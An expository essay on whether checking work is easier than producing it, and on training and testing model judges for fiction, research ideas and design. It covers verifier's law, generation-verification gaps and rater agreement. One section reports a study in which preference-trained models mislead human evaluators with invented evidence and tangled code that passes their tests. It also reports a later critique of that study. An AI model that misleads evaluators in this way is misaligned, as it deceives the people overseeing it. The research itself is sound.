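People's verdicts can train a judge or check its work only if people can tell good work from bad fast enough to keep up with generators. Many researchers expect that they can, because judging work usually takes less effort than producing it.

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, called it a very general principle that judging work is easier than producing it (*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, 2022). His examples include football fans, who can tell which team is winning without being able to play, and shoppers, who can compare phones they couldn't build. Employers also assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. Leike hoped that models could do most of the research on making AI systems safe while people concentrated on evaluating it.

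Academic research is a harder case. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they still agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. But if each committee accepts a quarter of papers, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.39. Leike also leaves open whether the accepted papers advance human knowledge.

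He compares the effort people put into writing and reviewing, but a model that generates papers reduces only the writing effort. If a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, one team of reviewers can keep up with about 83 authors. If a model cuts the writing to ten hours, the same team can't keep up with even one author, although reviewing a paper would still be far easier for a person than writing one unaided.

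Leike lists exceptions to the principle. It's easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is genuine, and people who buy food supplements would need a laboratory to know what is in them. Work designed to deceive may also be much harder to judge. If a reviewer can't safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said the real question is whether the principle holds for the tasks people care about, and claimed that it does for academic research.

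### Wentworth's counterexample

Wentworth argued in 2022 that judging isn't always easier than producing, and gave a problem from computer science where judging is harder. A program halts if it eventually stops running. It's easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

He thinks people believe that checking is easier than solving because they think of problems such as solving equations or guessing passwords, where a correct answer is easy to recognise. Checking is easier than solving for problems whose solutions are easy to check, but that is a much weaker claim, and it doesn't help with a problem that isn't known to be of this kind.

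A client who orders a program can avoid Wentworth's difficulty by rejecting anything that doesn't obviously halt. This works as long as the programs that look fine are fine. But rewarding work that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards work that fools the reviewer, an objection raised about delegating research in a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that this question accounts for most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate almost any task and reject bad results. But checking can be easier than producing and still be hard. Detecting hidden faults in a refrigerator, for example, may be hard but still far easier than building a better one. Someone who has to vouch for a generated program needs to be able to check it well,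 and that may be too hard even if it is easier than writing the program.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei (2025) argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that how much easier or harder it is to check work than to produce it depends on the task. Checking a completed Sudoku takes much less time than solving it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

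People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing for it. Anyone can mark a mathematics competition with an answer key, and thorough tests show whether a program works without anyone having to read it. Writing the key or the tests takes expertise, but people only have to do it once, however many attempts they check.

Verifier's law is Wei's claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable, and predicts that within a few years models will solve every solvable problem that meets all five. As evidence, Wei notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions and that models have solved most of them. But Wei says that benchmarks that don't meet these conditions would struggle to become popular. The popular benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about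 how models do on tasks that are harder to verify.

Applied to four pieces of work, the conditions give roughly these results:

| Wei's condition | Sorting function | Software design | Short story | Poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what is good | Yes | Partly | Partly | On legibility, less on looks |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No | No | For a first impression |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many engineers | Only with many readers | Only with many viewers |
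| The check closely tracks quality | With thorough tests | No | Not if the reader skims | Not at a glance |
| The check can rank solutions | By speed | Roughly | Roughly | Roughly |

The sorting function comes closest to meeting them all. It falls short on ranking, because every function that sorts correctly passes the same tests, though timing them can show which are faster. Someone also has to decide what counts as correct in unclear cases, such as whether two customers with the same surname should stay in their original order.

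A software design is hard to judge mainly because its results take a long time to appear and are an unreliable guide to its quality. One engineer may want a design that makes new payment methods easy to add, while another thinks the extra complexity isn't worth it. Who is right depends on what customers ask for next year. Even then, the team will have seen only how the design it chose turned out, and a good team can make a poor design work.

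Even a short story takes minutes to read, and careful readers may still disagree about it. A passer-by can tell within seconds whether the date on a poster is legible. But if the poster is meant to fill a concert hall, nobody will know whether it worked until the night of the concert, and even then a large audience may have come because the band was already popular.

A model judge removes some of these obstacles because it can score thousands of stories at once and rank them. But it doesn't make people agree on what makes a story good, and its scores may not track quality closely. If Wei's law is right, training will then produce stories that the judge scores highly, which is how overoptimisation begins.

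### Whether models can judge what they produce

Judging may also be harder than producing for a model, even where it is easier for people. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising a document. Each task had two versions, one for writing a response and one for choosing the right response from several. On ten of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing and worse at choosing.

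GPT-4 picked the correct summary of a document 100% of the time when the other summaries were about something else, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high even when the errors were subtle.

West and colleagues also asked models about their own work. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one. The researchers assumed that people could answer such questions about their own writing, but didn't test this.

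These results are a poor guide to current models, at least on questions of fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct statement before they could supply the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they also lost the ability to supply the answer before the ability to recognise it.

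Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When asked whether a given score was correct, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores. In the experiment with invented facts, though, the models could sometimes recognize correct answers at well above chance even when they could supply almost none.

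Neither study refutes the other, because West and colleagues compared models with people, while Davidson and colleagues compared two abilities of the same model. Models may now be better at checking facts than at recalling them, yet still worse than people at choosing between two subtly different summaries. To find out whether the paradox has disappeared, someone would have to repeat the 2023 tests with current models and a human comparison.

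Davidson and colleagues also changed an invented fact and trained the models only on the new version. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but when checking answers, they wrongly accepted the old one as well as the new one.

They treat aesthetic judgement as a separate case because nobody can measure its accuracy objectively. But they note that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, much as people can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him.

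### What a model gains from its own judgement

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's answers improve when it discards the ones it judges to be bad. They call this the generation–verification gap. When answers are either right or wrong, it comes to:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to mathematics problems and 40 are right. If it keeps 30 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, accuracy rises from 40% among all the answers to 50% among those it keeps, a gap of 10 percentage points. If it keeps half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, accuracy stays at 40% and the gap is zero. When the gap is positive, developers can improve the model by training it on the answers it kept, without human verdicts.

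On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own work. Song and colleagues also measured the gap as a share of the improvement still possible (10 points out of 60 in the example). Among larger models, this share grew steadily with the amount of computing used in pretraining, though only for some ways of asking for a verdict.

The results were very different for trivia questions and for small Sudoku puzzles, on a grid of four by four. These are the figures for two sizes of Qwen-2, an open model:

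| Task | Parameters | Accuracy of all answers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Trivia | 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| Sudoku | 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Sudoku | 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues expected the gap to disappear on trivia, because a model that never learned a fact can't supply or check it. This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models recognise facts before they can supply them. The difference may arise because Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas Song and colleagues had each model check its own mistakes, which it was presumably more likely to find plausible.

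The Sudoku results show that a task can be easy to check in principle without being easy for a particular judge. Only the largest models could follow the rules well enough to gain from checking, but they gained more on Sudoku than on mathematics.

The gains also run out. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models' answers became less varied, possibly because they had settled on wrong answers to some questions. A model that filters its own stories might similarly reach a point where it can no longer pick out the better ones.

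Song and colleagues also had models judge one another's answers to mathematics problems. The gap was larger with a more capable judge and smaller with a more capable generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot. If the same is true of human judges, human review will become less useful as generators improve, because people don't become better judges with each new model.

### Generators that become more convincing

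*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. It used two tasks with known answers to compare models before and after this training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a solution to a difficult problem.

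Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer to decide whether the model was right. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Participants earned more for correct decisions, and none of them knew which version of the model had produced the work.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried a reward model trained on general chat preferences and another trained on people's verdicts about similar answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. The last two columns below show how often people approved an answer that was wrong:

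| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, the share of people's verdicts that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

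The trained models' mistakes were harder to find. In the reading task, their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. Their incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Some of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

There is now good reason to doubt that ordinary preference training caused all this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

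The original figures aren't a reliable way to estimate how much standard training misleads people, but they still record how these evaluators responded to the trained models' work. If the bugs caused the models' behaviour, the experiment shows that a badly designed reward can produce work that careful, paid evaluators are more likely to approve by mistake.

### Helping people to judge

Assisted evaluation is meant to give reviewers something easier to check than the whole work. Finding a fault in a 2,000-line program might take all day, while confirming that the program crashes when given an empty list takes a minute. A model can write critiques that point to possible faults, and a person can then check each one. Leike reports that in one experiment people found 50% more flaws with a model's critiques than without them, even though the task wasn't hard for people.

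A critique can't help with a flaw it doesn't mention, so even ten accurate critiques don't show that a program has no other faults. Leike describes a way to look for flaws that a model detects but leaves out, by comparing how well it can tell good answers from bad ones with how well its critiques explain what is wrong. The difference was small, but it didn't shrink in larger models.

Debate has two models argue for opposing answers. In the reading task, one might quote a sentence that seems to support the wrong answer, and the other could quote the next sentence, which reverses the meaning of the first. The judge can then compare two sentences instead of searching the whole passage. This works only if false claims are usually harder to defend than to expose, and even then a judge may side with the model that argues better.

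Leike hoped to build on such help through recursive reward modelling, in which people judge work with help from models, their judgements train better models, and those models help people judge harder work. He doesn't expect the process to continue indefinitely.

Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of assisted evaluation hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading mistakes. Evidence from 2026 suggests that help from models has limits even on simpler questions. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 basketball game, and that Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 about each score separately, it accepts only Alice's about 70% of the time and only Bob's about 2% of the time. The rest of the time it accepts both or neither, so they don't learn who is right.

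Checking an answer with a second model may not show whether it is right. On share prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were each right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong about the same prices more than twice as often as expected by chance. This supports Catalini and colleagues' assumption that models share blind spots, though only on factual questions.

Critiques are probably less useful for fiction. Readers can quickly confirm a reported contradiction in the plot, but if the criticism is that the ending is sentimental, they have to return to the story and decide whether that is true and whether it makes the story worse.

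### What a proof checker leaves open

Mathematics has some of the best tools for checking work. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check whether each step follows from earlier ones. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors.

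If a proof passes the check, we know that it establishes the formal statement without having to read the proof. Someone still has to read the statement, because a small mistake in a definition can turn a difficult theorem into a trivial one.

The check also can't show whether the theorem is worth knowing. A program could correctly prove the sums of many pairs of 900-digit numbers, but no mathematician would want to read the proofs. An expert who needed an hour to judge the importance of each manuscript would take about 18 forty-hour weeks to judge all 722.

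The collection includes a result about a famous problem, the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Readers could save time by starting with results like this one, but they would miss an important answer to a question that nobody had thought to ask.

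## Whether people agree enough for a standard to be learned

Two careful readers of a story may give opposite verdicts and both stand by them, whereas a proof checker gives the same verdict every time. If a model learns to judge from people's verdicts, its judgements about what people prefer can't be more definite than the people's own.

### The agreement ceiling

Suppose 65% of readers prefer story A to story B, and a model judge that sees only the two stories has to guess which one a randomly chosen reader prefers. If it says A with probability q, its chance of being right is

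0.65 × q + 0.35 × (1 − q)

This is highest when q is 1, so the best strategy is always to say A, which is right 65% of the time. A larger model or more training data can't improve on that. Over many pairs, the ceiling on accuracy is the average size of the majority. If half the pairs split readers 65 to 35 and the other half split them 90 to 10, the ceiling is 77.5%.

A judge can score higher when predicting a panel's majority verdict than when predicting one reader's, but a small panel's majority often differs from the majority of all readers. When 65% of all readers prefer A, a panel of three will choose A about 72% of the time, and a panel of 21 about 92% of the time. So 72% accuracy could be the best possible score on a test that uses panels of three, but a poor score on one that uses panels of 21.

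Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. If chance agreement is 50% and every pair divides readers equally sharply, then

ceiling = (1 + √kappa) / 2

A kappa of 0.41 gives a ceiling of about 82%, and a kappa of 0.08 gives about 64%. If readers disagree more on some pairs than on others, the true ceiling is a little lower.

### Trained readers and general readers

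*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgements of 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing with those of 516 college-educated general readers. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgements.

The 28 trained writers also wrote the human excerpts. They and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors. The instructions included 20 samples of that author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen. Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which, and nobody judged their own work. To judge quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose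 the closer imitation.

In a second test, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the excerpts were meant to imitate.

| Model and question | Readers | Odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | Trained | 0.13 | 26% | 0.41 |
| Prompted, quality | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
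| Prompted, style | Trained | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Prompted, style | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | Trained | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned, style | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The odds ratio makes the choices look more lopsided than they were, because it divides the odds of a reader picking the AI excerpt by the odds of picking the human one. If readers pick the AI excerpt a quarter of the time, those odds are 1 to 3 and 3 to 1, so the ratio is one ninth. The shares for the prompted models are calculated from their odds ratios by reversing this arithmetic. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the other shares directly.

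When the AI excerpts came from prompted models, trained readers chose the human excerpt for quality about three times in four, while general readers leaned towards the AI excerpt. The general readers' preference was far too consistent overall to be luck, but knowing one general reader's choice was very little help in predicting another's.

### Whether experts detect something that models lack

The results for prompted models suggest that trained readers notice faults that general readers miss, including clichés. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, and the more machine-like it rated an excerpt, the less trained readers liked it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link, and most of it remains unexplained.

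When a model was fine-tuned on an author's books, the detector flagged only 3% of its excerpts, and trained readers preferred them to the human ones. The readers' agreement about quality rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67, so they weren't guessing. In short passages, fine-tuning removed most of what they had disliked in the prompted writing. This is strong evidence against the claim that experts can always detect something missing from a model's prose.

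The evidence is weaker for longer or more original work. A 450-word excerpt doesn't test whether a writer can sustain a plot, and the human writers were imitating other people's styles instead of using their own. The trained readers' preference on quality was also modest. It was based on 270 judgements of 30 AI excerpts, and the margin of error puts it between about 52% and 63%. GPT-4o had also corrected the grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned models' excerpts before anyone read them.

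The study also tested models as writers, but did not test whether they could judge which of two excerpts was better. The fine-tuned model learned from books that writers had revised and publishers had accepted, so people's judgement had already shaped its examples.

### Consensual assessment

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed the consensual assessment technique, which measures creativity without saying what it consists of. *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) quotes her definition, under which a work is creative if "appropriate observers independently agree" that it is. By appropriate observers she meant people who know the domain, such as poets for poems.

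A researcher using the technique first collects works made for the same task, for example 30 poems about autumn. Each judge reads them in a different random order and scores the creativity of each poem relative to the others. The judges don't confer, and the researcher gives them no rubric or training, because the aim is to record the standard they already have. If their scores are consistent enough, the researcher averages them. The usual minimum is a reliability of 0.70, where 1 is perfect consistency. Like a reward model's scores, these averages only rank the works against one another.

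The technique relies on experts because people can agree and still be bad judges. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, imagine asking people to rate films in a language they don't understand, without subtitles. The ratings might be consistent, but nobody would take them as a measure of the films' quality.

Kaufman and Baer also compare experts' and 106 college students' ratings of the same poems. The students' combined scores were very consistent, with a reliability of 0.94 against the experts' 0.83, but the correlation between the two groups' scores was only 0.22. For short stories it was 0.71, so how far students can stand in for experts depends on the type of work.

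A standard formula shows how the students' scores could be so consistent when any two students hardly agreed:

reliability of n judges = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r, the average correlation between two judges, is 0.12, the combined scores of ten judges have a reliability of 0.58 and those of 106 judges have a reliability of 0.94, which is what Kaufman and Baer found for the students. A large enough group produces stable scores even when any two judges agree very weakly, but those scores may reflect a standard that experts reject. A reward model trained on a million comparisons from people who don't know the field can learn such a standard too.

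Experts don't always agree with one another. In a study of children's musical compositions that Kaufman and Baer describe, music teachers agreed with one another and with music theorists, but the three composers didn't agree among themselves. Cseh and Jeffries note that Amabile found artists no more consistent than other people when judging collages, perhaps because nearly everyone has some experience of collage.

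The technique can't reveal that a whole field is mistaken, because it treats the experts' agreement as the standard. Kaufman and Baer accept that experts may fail to recognise work that changes their field, and that their standards change over time. A model trained on the verdicts of today's experts would have the same limitation.

### Learning the experts' standard

When people disagree, a developer can train the judge only on experts' judgements, which gives it a more definite target. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' test of prompted models, the ceiling for quality was roughly 82% with trained readers and 64% with general readers.

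There is some evidence that outsiders can learn an expert standard from examples. In one experiment that Kaufman and Baer review, five people with graduate training in psychology looked at drawings along with experts' ratings of them. They then rated 20 new drawings, and their scores correlated with those of five artists at about 0.9. This is much like training a reward model on experts' ratings. But the new drawings came from the same kind of task as the examples, and Kaufman and Baer doubt that such training would carry over from poems to short stories, let alone to paintings.

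AI companies already pay experts to judge generated work. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* reports that Surge, a company that helps AI laboratories train their models, has poets compare generated poems. Contra, a hiring platform, says that leading designers, writers and video editors can earn about $50 to $250 an hour for such work.

Someone still has to choose the experts, which is Hume's problem of finding the true judges. A Pulitzer Prize winner may be a poor judge of poems by nine-year-olds, and someone who knows haiku well may not know sonnets. Surge's Nick Heiner told Fast Company that the result also depends on the taste of the people who select and direct the experts. Those people decide what the instructions say and whose verdicts count for more.

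The right choice also depends on what the judge is for. Kaufman and Baer suggest that the Academy Awards may better predict which films will influence later film-makers, while the People's Choice Awards may better predict which will make money. A literary magazine has reason to want a judge trained on experts' judgements, while a publisher of holiday thrillers may do better with one trained on the judgements of people who buy them. Experts have more authority on a story's worth than on its usefulness to other readers.

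### Averaging everyone

Developers can instead pool everyone's judgements and train one reward model on them. They then don't have to decide who counts as an expert, but the work the model scores highest may be nobody's favourite.

Readers might be split equally between those who like horror, romance and satire best, while all of them rank a gentle family story second. When they compare the family story with the horror story, the horror readers choose horror and the other two thirds choose the family story. The family story also wins two thirds of its comparisons with the romance and with the satire. A reward model trained on these choices would give the family story its highest score, even though it is no reader's first choice.

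Training a generator against a pooled score can also turn a slight preference into nearly uniform output. Suppose 60% of raters prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose. The reward model gives plain prose an advantage of about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. A generator that always produces the higher-scoring version will write only plain prose, so the 40% never get the style they prefer.

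The usual penalty for drifting from the original model softens this effect. If β is the weight of the penalty, then in theory fully trained generators follow the rule

new odds of plain prose = old odds × exp(0.41 / β)

Suppose the generator wrote plain and ornate prose equally often before training. With a β of 1, it writes plain prose 60% of the time after training, which matches the raters' preferences. With a β of 0.1, it writes plain prose about 98% of the time. How much variety remains depends on how hard developers optimise as well as how much raters disagree.

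### Evidence of sameness

Current models give similar answers to open-ended requests, though researchers disagree about how similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested models on 100 requests that each had many good answers. It found that each model tended to repeat itself and that different models often gave much the same response, sometimes sharing long stretches of wording. Human annotators, by contrast, often disagreed about which response was best.

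In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this. One of the original study's main examples was that models' metaphors about time fell into just two clusters, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that they didn't divide that way. They also object that the study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but they found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. They leave open whether the larger claim is true.

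Human answers to the same requests are a better baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared them with answers from 23 models in 13 languages, using a similarity measure on which identical answers score 1. Repeated answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for human answers. If the human answers came from different people, it is fairer to compare them with answers from different models, which had a similarity of 0.750. The gap is then smaller, but the models' answers were still more alike than the human ones.

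These studies don't show that averaging raters' verdicts causes the sameness. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* concludes that neither preference training nor reliance on English text can fully explain it. A direct test would train copies of one model on either pooled or separate verdicts, then compare how varied their writing is.

The evidence for design is mostly anecdotal. Ben Blumenrose, an investor and designer, told Fast Company that he can still recognise AI-generated websites by their gradients, floating dashboards and pill-shaped elements, but expects to lose that ability within a year.

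### Learning each person's taste

The ceiling of 65% applies to a judge that knows nothing about the reader. If 65% of readers firmly prefer story A and the rest firmly prefer story B, a judge that has learned each reader's taste could be right every time. But if every reader wavers and picks A 65% of the time, knowing the reader doesn't raise the ceiling.

Developers can distinguish firm preferences from wavering ones by asking the same readers again later. Firm readers would all repeat their choice, while wavering readers would do so only about 55% of the time. But this requires a record of who made each choice, and many datasets of human judgements appear to discard the raters' identities. Without them, a developer can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise and how much is a difference in taste that a model could learn.

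Two studies from 2026 tried to learn the tastes of individual scientists. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two doctoral researchers each rate 2,000 generated research ideas, and trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings. They then tested both models on pairs of new ideas that a researcher had rated differently:

| Whose ratings the model had to predict | Model trained on the first researcher | Model trained on the second researcher |
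|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| Second researcher | 74.6% | 80.0% |

Each researcher's own model predicted their choices best, but the other researcher's model was only two to five points behind, so most of what the models learned was common to both people. Reward models trained on the ratings of three language models predicted the researchers' choices much less well, with 46% to 67% accuracy. Those models also had a literature review to read, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the two people agreed more with each other than with the language models.

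Gu and colleagues then used each personal reward model to train a small generator of research ideas. The first researcher preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 pairs, and the second did in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce a result at least as good as the first about one time in ten, and as the second about three times in ten. Neither researcher compared ideas from their own generator with ideas from the other's, so we can't tell from these results whether the personal training helped.

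Rating 2,000 ideas is a lot of work for one person. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only 15 comparisons from each of seven quantum researchers. Its system starts with a general model of which research proposals are better, based on six criteria such as novelty and depth. It then reweights the criteria to fit each researcher's choices, and adds rules for cases where reweighting isn't enough.

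Some of the researchers made opposite choices about the same pairs of proposals, which a single ranking can't reproduce. But personalising the model improved its predictions only slightly on average. On ten new comparisons per researcher, the general model scored 0.680 and the personalised one 0.693, with confident choices weighted more heavily. The test had only 70 comparisons, so the difference amounts to about one choice.

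Neither study shows that tastes are nearly the same. Fifteen comparisons may be too few to reveal a person's taste, and people in one field share much of their training. Tastes may differ more in fiction, where general readers' kappa was as low as 0.08, but confirming this would require checking how often those readers repeat their own choices.

A personal judge may also learn its owner's mistakes along with their taste, since choices alone don't separate the two.

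## How well model judges match expert judgement

A model judge can agree with raters often without assessing the quality of the work. If raters preferred the longer story in 70% of pairs, a judge that always chose the longer story would agree with them 70% of the time. Researchers have tested model judges on fiction, academic prose and visual design, but some of the tests don't rule out such shortcuts, and many of the raters weren't experts.

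### Position and length

A language model that compares two works in one prompt may favour the first or the second regardless of their content. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of posters, and the experts' choice comes first in 95 of them because of how the data was assembled. A judge that always picks the first poster scores 95%. If the tester swaps every pair and runs the test again, the same judge scores 5%, so its average across both runs is 50%.

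Most judges have only a partial position bias. For example, a judge might pick the same story in both orders for 60 of 100 pairs, agreeing with the experts on 48 of them, and pick whichever story comes first for the other 40. It gets half of those 40 right on average across the two orders, so its overall accuracy is 68%. Swapping the order shows that the judge had a stable preference in only 60 pairs and matched the experts on 80% of those. Averaging removes the bias from the overall score, but a user still has no reliable verdict on the other 40 pairs. A reward model that scores each work separately can't have a position bias.

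Length is another common shortcut. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests model judges on pairs of stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The story with more votes was the longer one in 65% of the initial pairs. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained on data without this balancing strongly preferred longer stories, and its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at about 70%.

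Length can also raise a work's score on a rubric. In early experiments, Li and colleagues gave models no word limit when asking them to write a missing section of an academic paper. The models wrote up to two or three times as much as the human authors had, which tended to increase their scores. In later experiments, the researchers told the models to stay within about 15% of the original length.

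### Choosing between two stories

The LitBench test has 2,480 pairs of stories written by people, and a separate set of 43,827 pairs is available for training. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also required every story to have at least ten votes and left out pairs with nearly equal votes.

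They gave the test to language models with written instructions, and to small models that they had trained on the other pairs:

| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| Llama 8B, trained as a reward model | 78% |

The trained model therefore scored about 20 percentage points higher than one of the same size without this training, and five points higher than the best prompted model. With this many pairs, the margin of error is less than two points, so that five-point lead is unlikely to be due to luck. But the prompted models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

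Training on more pairs didn't make up for filtering them less. Fein and colleagues also trained small reward models on sets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs that had gone through fewer of their filters, and both models did worse than one trained on the 43,827 pairs.

The trained judges learned to predict votes on one Reddit forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. They acknowledge that people also vote for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Since trained and general readers can have opposite preferences, a judge that predicts these votes well might be poor at predicting what a literary editor would choose.

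Fein and colleagues also tested whether the reward model could judge stories written by other models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Forty-six crowd-workers compared the two, choosing the story it had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this task.

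The best and worst of 64 stories should be among the easiest pairs to tell apart, so 57% is low. The stories may have been so alike that readers had no clear preference. Or the standard the reward model learned from human writing may not apply well to machine writing. The second would be a failure of independent judgement, and it would matter to a developer who wanted to use this reward model for best-of-N sampling.

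### Scoring one story at a time

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, used stories from the same forum and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, and had 115 volunteers rate them from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same stories without knowing who had written them. It scored each quality in a separate prompt so one score wouldn't influence the next.

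These are the average scores for four of the qualities:

| Quality | People on human stories | People on AI stories | Judge on human stories | Judge on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so its scores can't distinguish the best from the worst. The scale may be part of the reason, since a judge that gives two stories 5 out of 5 might still be able to choose between them if asked.

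The judge's scores for the human stories varied more. Tutone and colleagues compared them with people's scores using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of story pairs that both sets of scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, and was statistically significant for seven of the eleven qualities. These figures show a weak correlation, although Tutone and colleagues write in their discussion that the judge's scores "completely failed to correlate" with human judgements.

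If no scores were tied, a tau of 0.23 would mean that the judge and the people ordered 61.5% of pairs the same way. Many were tied, so this figure is rough, but it is close to what small open models achieved on LitBench. The two studies' results are therefore more similar than their conclusions.

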